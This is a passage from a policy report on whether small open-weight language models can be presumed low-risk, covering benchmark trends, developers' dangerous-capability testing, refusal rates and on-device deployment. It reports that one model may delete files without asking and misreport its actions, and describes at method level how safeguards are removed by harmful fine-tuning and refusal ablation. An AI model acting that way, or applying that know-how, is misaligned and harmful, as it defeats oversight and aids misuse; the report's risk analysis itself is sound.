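E4B gets about four fifths of the score of the larger model in its family on the exam, just over half on the tool-using conversations and less than two fifths on the long text. But it beats the older Gemma 3 27B on both of the longer tests, by 42.2% to 16.2% on the conversations and 25.4% to 13.5% on the long text. Small models have been overtaking older, larger ones on these longer tests too, though from a much lower starting point.

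OpenAI's two models show a less regular pattern. The 20b model nearly equalled the 120b on competition mathematics (91.7% vs. 92.5%) and on fixing bugs in real software (60.7% vs. 62.4%), but did much worse at helping simulated shop customers (54.8% vs. 67.8%). The gap was largest on the hardest health conversations, where the 20b scored 10.8 and the 120b scored 30.0.

Large models have the same problem. Inkling Small beat a 975-billion-parameter model from the same family on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but The Decoder reported that it did worse on factual knowledge and on tasks where it acts as an agent. According to kv.by, Thinking Machines warns users that Inkling 2 Mini may delete or overwrite files without asking, misreport what it has done and get stuck in loops, especially when fixing code.

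Anyone using such a model for a long, unsupervised cyberattack would also run into these faults. The faults would matter much less to a scammer, because each message is a short task and the scammer can read it before sending it.

### Does overtaking refute the presumption?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections than it had used before because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Nine months later, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model with freely downloadable weights, scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on a test of graduate-level science. The two models may still differ greatly in what they know, and one test does not show that Qwen3.5-9B could help someone make a weapon. But a developer who presumed that small models are low-risk would see no reason to check.

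On this view, the presumption fails at its last step, which assumes that a judgment about one generation of small models holds for the next. If models of a given size reach last year's best exam scores in about a year, a judgment that 8-billion-parameter models are harmless needs rechecking about once a year. The new model also lacks the protections of the one it matches. The argument holds even without proof that a small model has already done harm, as long as ability at a fixed size keeps rising, which it clearly does in reasoning.

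The opposite view is that small models have overtaken only models that were never dangerous. Most of the models in the table were restricted, but no developer had shown them to be dangerous. Little visible harm followed the release of the full GPT-2. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to keep GPT-3 and GPT-4o on its own servers, so their API-only status is weak evidence about risk.

gpt-oss-120b gives this view its best evidence. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as it could make it, and concluded that it still did not reach the company's "High" level for biological, chemical or cyber risk. If Qwen3.5-9B is about as capable as that, its release looks fairly reassuring. The comparison has a weakness, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data and an equal score on GPQA Diamond doesn't show that Alibaba did the same. Still, people who predicted harm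 from GPT-2 were wrong, and those who now worry about a small model because it matches GPT-4o may be making the same mistake.

If GPT-3 was harmless, the small models released so far may all have been reasonable to release, but this doesn't justify presuming that the next small model is low-risk. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so its smaller size of 13 billion can't be what made LLaMA-13B harmless. Both were harmless because neither could do enough damage, and a developer can't tell from a parameter count when a model will be able to.

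The presumption is easier to defend for harms that depend on a great deal of specialised knowledge. If Li is right, an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2028 will recall about as many obscure facts as one released today, so small size remains some reason to expect limited help with those harms. It is a weaker reason when the user can supply the missing documents, and it is hardly a reason at all to expect limited help with fraud or harassment.

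None of the scores in the table come from dangerous tasks, so they can't show whether a small open model has caught up with a larger one that its developer had judged dangerous.

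## Does testing the largest model clear the smaller ones?

Some developers test only the largest model in a family for dangerous abilities and treat the result as covering the smaller ones. This is sounder than presuming that small models are low-risk, because it starts from a measurement. If the largest model is safe to release and the others are weaker versions of it, they should be safe too. But a smaller model is sometimes better than the largest at a particular task, and a test of the large model's abilities is weak evidence of how well the small one refuses harmful requests or how many people will run it.

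### What developers have tested

The clearest example is *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for one of two small text models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that Meta released on 25 September 2024, according to NVIDIA. Meta had earlier run uplift tests on the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models to see whether they would help malicious people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks. It wrote that it had "determined that such testing also applies to the smaller 1B and 3B models". Meta had also tested the 405-billion-parameter model as a hacker's assistant and as an autonomous agent in ransomware attacks. It was slightly less sure that those results carry over, writing that "we broadly believe" they do.

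Readers can't check by what margin the large models passed. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues note in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that Meta says it has assessed its Llama models for such weapons risks but does not report its methods or results. Özcan and colleagues add that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

OpenAI published far more about its two gpt-oss models, but it also concentrated on the larger one:

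| What OpenAI tested | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, including coding and health | Yes | Yes |
| Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | Yes | Yes |
| Factual errors and social bias | Yes | Yes |
| Help with biological and chemical threats | Yes | Not reported |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Yes | Not reported |
| Danger after retraining the model to cause harm | Yes | Not reported |

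OpenAI says it focused on gpt-oss-120b because it is more capable than gpt-oss-20b. The case for releasing the 20b depends on that difference in capability. OpenAI discusses "the gpt-oss models" together when it considers the risk that a model could speed up AI research, but says elsewhere that it ran these evaluations on the 120b.

Google DeepMind tested every size of Gemma 4 without safety filters and reports "minimal policy violations" for all of them. The policies cover child abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexual content, hate speech and harassment. These tests measure how the released models behave, not how much help they could give once someone has removed their refusals.

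Alibaba's brief tests of Qwen2.5 also measured behaviour, and the models seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography or privacy. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Thinking Machines later reported doing the same for its Inkling models.

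### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers acted as an attacker who understands machine learning and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for the answers the trainer wants.

They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero, which they found was possible without lowering scores on general tests such as GPQA.

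For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned and gave it sets of questions, some of which they had built with outside experts. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers therefore used o3, a stronger OpenAI model available only through the company's servers, to insert errors into published procedures, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

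The retrained model scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by working in a laboratory, and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, which covers the final release version, o3 led on tacit knowledge too. Every model scored below the median scientist's 42% on a test of finding errors in published procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. The retrained model's average on these was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

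For cyberattacks, the researchers trained another copy on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The model improved slightly on harder, professional-level challenges kept out of training, but the gain was within the margin of error. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an attacker on a live network would risk getting caught.

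OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Without hints, every model scored 0%. Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with cybersecurity knowledge.

### Why scoring below o3 supported release

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities against a level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, so a model no more capable than o3 should also be below it. The 20b's clearance then takes two comparisons:

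gpt-oss-20b ≤ gpt-oss-120b ≤ o3 < High

Decent evidence supports the comparison between o3 and the 120b. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse, so refusals didn't lower o3's score, which the 120b had to stay under. OpenAI also asked the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

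The retrained model may have been only slightly below High, though. SecureBio's tests put it about level with o3, so it was about as far below High as o3 was. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had published the safety report for ChatGPT agent, a system it treated as High in biology.

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because other open models scored close to it on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had not retrained those models to be harmful, so the comparison probably understates what people could already do with them, which strengthens the case for release.

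### The inference, stated exactly

Let c(m) be the most help that a well-resourced attacker could get from model m with one kind of dangerous task, after removing its safeguards and retraining it. Let T be the level at which the developer would withhold the weights. For a family with variants m₁ to mₖ, from smallest to largest, the argument is

c(m₁) ≤ c(m₂) ≤ … ≤ c(mₖ) < T

The developer tests only whether the largest model falls below the capability threshold T, and assumes that capability never falls as size rises within the family. If the largest model is below T and the assumption holds, every smaller variant is also below T.

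If the largest model fails, the developer learns nothing about whether the smaller ones would pass. In the invented family from the start of this report, the largest model was over the threshold of 50 in every generation. Testing it would never have cleared the smaller variants, although both were harmless in the first generation. The developer would have had to test them to find that out.

So this argument can't justify publishing a small model when its larger sibling is too dangerous to publish, which is when people rely on the presumption. The argument works best for families like Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, where the developer published the largest model too. A developer may still keep a large model closed for other reasons after it passes testing. Meta, for example, was keeping Muse Spark closed when it inferred Muse Glimmer's cyberattack rating from Spark's.

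A test also gives only a lower limit on c(mₖ), because a cleverer attacker might get more out of the model. If the testers' best score is s and they missed a further g, then

c(mₖ) = s + g

Suppose the largest model scores 45, which is below the threshold, so the developer clears it and a smaller variant. If the testers missed 10 points, the largest model's true level is 55, which is over the threshold, and a smaller variant at 52 would be over it too.

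### Does danger rise with size?

Dombrowski and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that testing the largest model clears the smaller ones. They tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, before and after removing their safeguards.

They removed the safeguards in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The other was refusal ablation, which needs no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

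No public test combines realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would itself be risky. The researchers instead multiplied two separate measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Compliance is how often the model helped with 1,111 openly dangerous questions. Another language model wrote these questions, which cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

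Most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions when their safeguards were in place, but removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP barely changed when the safeguards were removed, but it rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion one. The product of compliance and accuracy therefore stayed low and roughly level across most of the original models but rose with size among those without safeguards. The researchers call the difference in this product with and without safeguards a model's safety gap, and it widened with size in both families.

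This supports the assumption that capability rises with size. It also shows why a developer has to remove the models' safeguards before comparing them, since most of the original models looked about equally harmless.

The figures are less reassuring about very small models than the trend suggests. The largest Llama has about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but if both complied 95% of the time, the largest would score 0.81 and the smallest 0.52. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing inflates these scores. After a correction for guessing, the smallest model can answer about 40% of the questions and the largest about 80%. Being able to answer half as many questions doesn't make a model half as dangerous, because some tasks may require almost all of the knowledge.

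The researchers warn that their measure is a proxy. A model might answer harmless multiple-choice questions well but dangerous questions poorly, so the product could overstate the danger. They also tested only two model families, with ordinary safeguards that were not designed to resist tampering.

Fine-tuning also made the models' answers to harmless questions worse, by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, with greater losses for smaller models. This modestly supports the presumption, since an attacker who removes a model's safeguards this way does more damage to a small model than to a large one. However, refusal ablation did little damage to models of any size.

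### When a smaller variant is the stronger one

Özcan and colleagues' view that size is an imperfect but usable proxy for risk fits this evidence when the difference in size is large. Meta's inference from its 405-billion-parameter model to its 1- and 3-billion-parameter models is therefore fairly safe. When models are closer in size, the smaller one is not always less capable. In Meta's results, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 equalled Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, at 32.8%, and almost equalled it at using software tools (67.0 against 67.1).

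OpenAI's 120b and 20b models are closer than their names suggest, because they use 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion parameters per token, respectively. With tools, the 20b scored 98.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 97.9% for the 120b. At medium effort, the 20b also fixed slightly more software bugs (53.2% to 52.6%). These differences are too small to mean much, but they show that the 20b is not weaker at everything.

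The 120b's lead is much clearer on facts. It answered 16.8% correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 6.7% for the 20b. The 120b's results are therefore better evidence about the 20b in biology, which depends heavily on specialised knowledge, than in hacking. In hacking, the main reassurance is that the 120b could not complete any of the simulated attacks, so the 20b could be somewhat better than the 120b and still be far from dangerous.

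Inkling Small is a stronger counterexample, because it beat the much larger model in its family on GPQA Diamond. Testing only the larger model would not have justified a developer in assuming that the smaller one was weaker at science.

A result for the largest model also applies only to its own generation. Gemma 4 12B scored 78.8% on GPQA Diamond, while Gemma 3 27B, an older model more than twice its size, scored 42.4%. OpenAI's researchers warn that even small open models may reach the High level for dangerous abilities if progress continues at a similar pace.

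Small variants can also have abilities that the largest one lacks. The three smallest Gemma 4 models accept audio, while the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models accept only text and images. Testing the 31-billion-parameter model therefore can't show whether someone could misuse the three smallest to process recorded speech, such as intercepted calls.

Differences in training data could matter in the same way. If a developer filtered hazardous biology out of the largest model's training data but not a smaller one's, the smaller model might have more knowledge of it. How much this matters depends on the filter. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this reduction. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering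 greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats.

### Did the testers get the most out of the largest model?

The largest model is usually the hardest to test thoroughly. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight high-end data-centre chips, which were not enough to run their standard tools on Llama 3.1 405B. They wrote separate code to fine-tune a compressed version and could not apply refusal ablation to it. The 405B model therefore faced fewer attacks than the smaller models, even though its score was meant to set the upper limit.

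An attacker with a fixed compute budget can also fine-tune a small model on more data than a large one. By the 6ND formula, the compute needed to fine-tune a 405-billion-parameter model on a million tokens would fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model on 405 million. In practice the attacker would probably run out of good data first, because specialised text about weapons is scarce. Even so, a developer who compares the two sizes after fine-tuning both on the same number of tokens may underestimate what an attacker could do with the smaller one.

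OpenAI's researchers list several ways they may have underestimated the 120b. Their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools. They did not try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

Attackers will also have years to improve on the testers' methods. Zhang argues that developers should state before testing what skills, money and time they assume an attacker has. OpenAI did this for skills and money. It assumed a strong attacker, which helps its case for the 20b, because a hobbyist is unlikely to make the 20b dangerous if someone with a million dollars can't do so with the 120b. But no developer can test a model against fine-tuning methods that don't exist yet. Zhang reports that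 the machine learning researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Refusals, mistakes and reach

The inference from larger to smaller models applies to capability but not to safeguards, because a smaller model may refuse less reliably than a larger one. In the Llama 3.2 card, Meta warned that systems using smaller models have "a different alignment profile" and told developers to check that their own systems were safe enough. Casper and colleagues note that pruning, distillation and quantization can all weaken a model's safeguards. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by pruning and distillation, and also offered quantized versions.

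OpenAI tested the refusals of both gpt-oss models, so we can compare them directly. These are the shares of conversations in which each model behaved safely:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7% | 86.6% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 81.7% | 74.4% |
| Threatening hate speech | 89.8% | 82.9% |
| Extremism | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Personal data | 88.8% | 92.1% |
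| Resisting a user who tries to override the system prompt | 78.0% | 63.9% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% |

The 20b did worse than the 120b in most of these tests, and it gave unsafe answers about minors four times as often (13.4% against 3.3%). But it did better on extremism, personal data and keeping the system prompt secret. A developer could not have predicted this pattern from the 120b's scores.

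Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that refusals improve with model size, because the larger original models knew more but did not give more dangerous help. But in their own results, Llama 3.3 70B complied with dangerous requests far more often than the other Llama models, including much smaller ones.

As with Mistral 7B, these differences matter mainly for people who use a model as its developer published it, not for determined attackers.

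Mistakes are different, because the largest model usually makes the fewest. On SimpleQA, the 120b gave wrong answers 78.2% of the time and the 20b 91.4%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, the 120b scored 57.6 and the 20b 42.5. Finding the larger model's medical advice acceptable would therefore be no reason to trust the smaller one's.

The total harm from a model depends on how many people use it as well as on its capability, so a limit on capability does not limit the total harm. The 120b model needs a chip with 80 GB of memory, while the 20b model runs on a machine with 16 GB, so more people can run it. If 100 people tried to commit some fraud with the larger model and 2% succeeded, while 1,000 people tried with the smaller one and 1% succeeded, the smaller model would lead to ten frauds instead of two, despite being half as useful to each fraudster. The result may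 be different for biological weapons, because more users add little risk if neither model gives a novice any real chance of success.

### Testing every size

Thinking Machines tested its smaller model, Inkling Small, as well as its largest, Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests of both models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their ability to use that knowledge, and ordinary misuse in 17 languages. The company then fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyberattack tests. It also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and her co-authors work, looked for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber abilities.

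The company concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, even if they didn't refuse harmful requests. It treated this conclusion as "important but not sufficient" and separately considered whether a model's accessibility, customisability or ability to handle images and audio might make harmful abilities easier to use. A developer can't learn any of this from the largest model's capability score.

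Thinking Machines tested more models than OpenAI but appears to have tested them less thoroughly. It describes training its models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines summarised its results without giving scores, so outsiders can't tell how close either model came to a dangerous level. It also based its conclusion on a comparison with what other developers had already published. Inkling Small has 276 billion parameters, so it is small only compared with the larger Inkling model. Neither company reported this kind of test for a model that fits on an ordinary laptop.

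The main reason for testing only the largest model is to save time and money, which is a good reason for some tests. An uplift trial needs volunteers, experts and weeks of work, and repeating it for five variants might teach a developer very little. But automated tests need the least compute for the smallest models. Dombrowski and colleagues' published tools can remove the safeguards from any model of up to about 300 billion parameters and test it on a single eight-chip machine, and their fine-tuning method needs only 51 examples.

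A sensible compromise would be to run the expensive studies on the largest model and the automated tests on every variant, with safeguards removed. If a small variant nearly matched the largest model at a relevant skill, or had an ability the largest lacked, the developer would study it separately. For Llama 3.2, that would have meant removing the safeguards from two models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and testing them. This would have been a minor expense for a company that had just trained a model with 405 billion parameters.

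## Does running a model on a phone or laptop require open weights?

In OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues predicted that language models would move from server farms to people's devices, because computing power kept getting cheaper and programmers were already working on the move. Their example was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which Hugging Face had converted to run on iPhones. Hugging Face could do this because OpenAI had published the weights.

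The prediction was right. By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). That is about 32 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in the example has. The review attributes this progress more to better small models than to better chips.

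Running a model on a phone or laptop doesn't require open weights. Apple and Google put language models on people's devices without openly releasing them. Developers now often mention phones and laptops when they publish small models, but on-device use can't by itself be a reason to publish weights.

### Why people want local models

A lawyer who runs a model on her own laptop can summarise a contract without sending it to another company. She can work without an internet connection and pays no fee for each request. She also doesn't have to wait for a distant server, though a slow laptop may take longer to write the answer. If she also controls her copy of the model, no provider can withdraw it or raise its price.

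Meta made many of these arguments for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models in *Llama 3.2* (2024). It recommended them for summarising and rewriting text on the device, and they ran on Qualcomm and MediaTek phone chips from the day of release. IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* identifies speed and privacy as perhaps their two most important advantages.

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini as "small enough to be deployed on a phone". At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1.9 GB. Microsoft also wrote that the model rivalled GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had kept behind an API.

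Google made the most explicit link between local use and openness. It said that the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, run offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It also said that the Apache 2.0 licence gives users "digital sovereignty", meaning control over their data, infrastructure and models. But a model can run offline without such a licence, and a user whose data never leaves the phone already has much of the control over data that Google promised.

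### Apple's on-device model

In 2025 Apple gave app developers access to the language model that runs on its devices, which has about 3 billion parameters. Apple had compressed most of the weights to 2 bits each. At that size, 3 billion parameters take up roughly 0.75 GB. Apple (2025) reports that compression lowered the model's score on a multilingual mathematics test by about 4.6% and raised its score on a general exam by 1.5%.

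App developers can send prompts to Apple's model, connect it to other software and use it without paying for each request. They can also train an adapter, a small set of added numbers that teaches the model a new skill, but they have to retrain the adapter whenever Apple updates the model. Apple's software checks the model's inputs and outputs.

Apple also restricts use by contract. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces what appears to be a clause from Apple's developer agreement requiring developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails". In the forum post *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer quotes another notice that forbids programs from using Apple's models "except as expressly permitted", and asks whether a Mac app could use the model through an interface that Apple's tool provides on the user's computer.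 Gemma 4's licence already permits this kind of use, so a developer building on it would not need to ask Google.

In June 2026 Apple announced two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger model stays in the device's flash storage, and the software loads only the part suited to each prompt into working memory. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time. The model needs Apple's most capable chips, but it has twice the usual maximum number of parameters for a small model, so a model that runs on a personal device is no longer necessarily small.

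### Gemini Nano

Google's closed on-device model, Gemini Nano, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026). On Android, a system service called AICore downloads, updates and runs the model. An app sends a request to AICore and gets an answer back, much as it would with a cloud API, but the model runs on the phone.

Chrome manages its own copy of the model. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser tests the computer's graphics hardware, then downloads a version with, for example, 2 or 4 billion parameters. Each time Chrome starts, it checks for a newer model and switches to it automatically. It deletes the model if the disk gets too full, an employer's policy disables the feature, or the user hasn't met other conditions for 30 days.

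Closed weights stored on users' devices are not secret. Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) located Gemini Nano's weights in a 3 to 4 GB file in Chrome's user data folder, after users complained that the browser had downloaded it without telling them. A Hugging Face user offers what they describe as a copy taken from the browser, under the title *gemini nano extracted from chrome*. A closed model on millions of computers is easier to copy than one on a guarded server, so before shipping it, its developer should consider what people could do with a stolen copy.

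Google also publishes close relatives of the models it manages. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Google employees Chou and Chang (2026) called the open Gemma 4 models "the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano", which was due on devices later that year. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the faster version of Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 E2B and the more capable one on E4B. Google's controls on Gemini Nano 4 may protect people who use ordinary apps, but anyone can still download the underlying Gemma 4 model.

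Microsoft also uses both routes. Phi Silica, which Microsoft calls part of a "sister-series" to its Phi models, ships inside Windows. App developers access it through Windows, whereas anyone can download Phi-3-mini and run it with the software of their choice.

### From local use to open release

The argument for publishing small models because people want to run them locally has four premises and a conclusion:

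1. People benefit from running language models on their own devices.
2. Only small models fit on those devices.
3. A model can run on a device only if its weights are there.
4. Once the weights are on people's devices, the developer has lost control of them.
5. So a developer that wants people to have these benefits should release its small models openly.

Privacy may not always require a local model. Apple runs its larger models on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute, which it says never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. If that's true, users can get much of the privacy of a local model, but they need an internet connection and have to trust Apple's design.

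Phones and laptops can only run models up to a certain size, but that limit keeps rising, as Apple's 20-billion-parameter model shows. A device needs a model's weights to run it without a server.

A company can put a model's weights on a device without giving up all control over them. Google and Apple decide which version of their on-device models most people run, filter the output and set terms for app developers. They can lose control of a copy if someone extracts it, but most users will never try. Publishing the same weights would give up these controls for everyone at once.

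The conclusion also needs a comparison that the premises leave out. The NTIA defined marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks, as what open weights add compared with closed models or other technologies. Applied to a model on a device, open release is worthwhile if

B(open) − B(managed) > R(open) − R(managed)

In a managed release, the developer puts the model on devices but controls it through the operating system or browser. Suppose an open small model would bring people 100 units of benefit, and a managed version would bring them 80. Open release then adds 20 units. The developer should weigh the extra risk of open release against those 20 units, not all 100, because people could have had the other 80 without it.

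### Which benefits depend on openness?

| Benefit | Would a managed model on the device be enough? |
|---|---|
| Keeping documents on the device | Yes, if the surrounding software doesn't send them elsewhere |
| Working offline | Yes, after the download |
| Avoiding network delays | Yes, if the hardware is fast enough |
| No fee for each request | Yes |
| Teaching the model a narrow skill | Often, with an adapter |
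| Retraining the whole model | No |
| Studying its internal calculations | No |
| Keeping one version indefinitely | No |
| Running it on hardware the developer doesn't support | No |

Most of the advantages that developers advertise require only that the model run locally. The main exception is independence from a provider, which matters a great deal to some users. For example, a clinic might spend six months checking that a model summarises patient notes accurately. If the clinic has its own copy of an open model, it can keep using the version it checked. If it relies on Gemini Nano in Chrome, the browser may replace that version overnight, and Google warns that a website's code can't find out which version is installed. Chrome can also delete the model while someone is using it.

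Apple reserves the right to change, suspend or remove any of its AI features without notice. A user can accept that risk for a feature that rewrites emails, but a business that depends on the model may not be able to.

Open weights also help people whom the managed models leave out. Chrome can download Gemini Nano only on a computer with at least 22 GB of free storage and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or at least 16 GB of ordinary memory with four processor cores. Apple says its features may not be available in every language or country. Volunteers can adapt an open model to a neglected language or an old computer even if the model's developer wouldn't profit from doing so.

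Some developers, such as Mistral, have a further reason to publish weights because they don't control an operating system, and open release is probably Mistral's easiest way onto phones. Google, Apple and Microsoft can distribute a managed model to millions of people through their own operating systems. A developer that can't realistically offer a managed version can fairly count more of the benefits of local use in favour of openness. It could still put a closed model in its own app or license one to a phone maker, but either option would reach fewer programmers and leave users dependent on the company.

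A hospital that needs full control of its copy of a model could also get the weights under a contract, as OpenAI's research partners did in 2019. This would take negotiation and wouldn't suit a hobbyist.

### What happens to the safeguards?

Moving a model from a server to a device weakens several safeguards, and opening its weights weakens them further.

| Safeguard | API-only model | Managed model on a device | Open-weight model |
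|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | On the developer's servers | In the operating system, browser or app | Only if the person running the model uses them |
| Watching for patterns of abuse | Possible | Difficult if the device keeps no record | Not possible for copies people run themselves |
| Stopping an abusive user | The developer can close the account | The developer may have a right to do so but not notice the abuse | No account to close |
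| Repairing a fault | The developer changes its servers | An automatic update, once the device connects | Each user decides whether to install it |

If a certain phrase got Gemini Nano to write fraudulent invoices, Google could send out a new model or filter, and most devices would eventually install it.

Managed models keep some protection because they come with filters. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, by Google engineers Zhang and Couque (2024), describes how AICore checks both the prompt and the answer before the app receives anything. Google also trains the model for safety and, where it can, adds safety examples when adapting it to a particular app.

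Google's *Gemini Nano* says that AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them. This is good for privacy, but it means Google can't look back and notice that someone asked for 500 versions of a phishing message, each of which looked harmless to the filter. Apple's terms let it suspend people for abusive or illegal use, but that right is of little use if nobody sees the abuse. Chrome can delete Gemini Nano, but Google doesn't list misuse as a reason for doing so.

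The lack of records to investigate is due to privacy as much as to where the model runs. A server that never stores what people write, as Apple promises of its own servers, leaves no records either, though it can still filter requests as they arrive and cut off someone who sends too many.

Defenders of local models reply that developers can supply filters for open models as well. According to the AI data company Encord, Llama 3.2 comes with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety tool. Microsoft lets app developers set how strictly Phi Silica filters violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Such filters are useful to someone building a homework app for children, but anyone running an open model can leave them off, just as they can leave out Mistral 7B's guardrail prompt.

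Operating systems could in principle add a control that the model's user can't remove, but they are making it easier to run other models. Apple (2026) introduced Core AI, which lets app developers run their own language models on Apple devices. The guardrails Apple described in 2025 are part of the software for its own model, so developers who use a different model would presumably have to add their own guardrails. On most laptops, people can install a program that runs any open model anyway.

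Server-side safeguards are imperfect too. The NTIA pointed out that people can trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, and can sometimes remove their protections by fine-tuning them through an API. A developer that releases a small model openly therefore loses only imperfect protection, but it also loses the chance to learn from an attack and stop the next one.

### A benefit is not a measurement of risk

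A model that is useful on phones and laptops can be worth releasing even if a few people misuse it, but its usefulness isn't evidence that the risk is low. A hospital may badly need a model that works offline, and the same model could help a fraudster a little or a lot.

Fitting on a phone is some indirect evidence that a model is low-risk, since a model of a few gigabytes can store only a limited number of facts. This evidence gets weaker as small models improve and as users find ways to get better results from them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites research in which Llama 3.2 1B outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model by searching through many possible answers.

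A developer therefore needs to run the same tests on a phone-sized model as on any other open release, then weigh the results against the benefits that only openness provides. If the tests show little danger, independence and wider access may easily be enough to justify publishing the weights. If they show that the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, a managed on-device version would be a poor compromise, because anyone who copies the file can share it. The developer would have to keep that model on its servers, so users couldn't use it offline.

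## Which sizes of open model are downloaded and adapted most?

People download small open models far more often than large ones. Among models that generate text, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. But nearly all the download statistics come from Hugging Face, and downloads are a poor measure of use. At one company that sells access to many hosted models, very large models account for most of the use of open models.

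### Most of the tiny models can't write

Small models' share of downloads is highest in counts that include every kind of model. An analysis published on Hugging Face (2025) looked at the 50 developers with the most downloads, who accounted for 80% of the site's total on 1 October 2025. Where the size was known, 92.5% of their downloads were of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and 40% were of models with fewer than 100 million. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports an August 2026 count of all models whose publishers state a size. In that count, models under 1 billion parameters made up 83% of all-time downloads, and models above 100 billion made up about 1%.

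Many of these small models are embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar passages. Others are classifiers, which sort text or images into categories such as spam and not spam. In the October 2025 analysis, the type of text model that usually does these jobs accounted for more than 45% of downloads, while the type behind chatbots accounted for 9.5%.

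The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads across about 1,500 text-generating models between November 2023 and March 2026. An embedding model can't draft a scam email or explain a laboratory procedure, so its popularity isn't evidence of how risky it is to publish small chat models.

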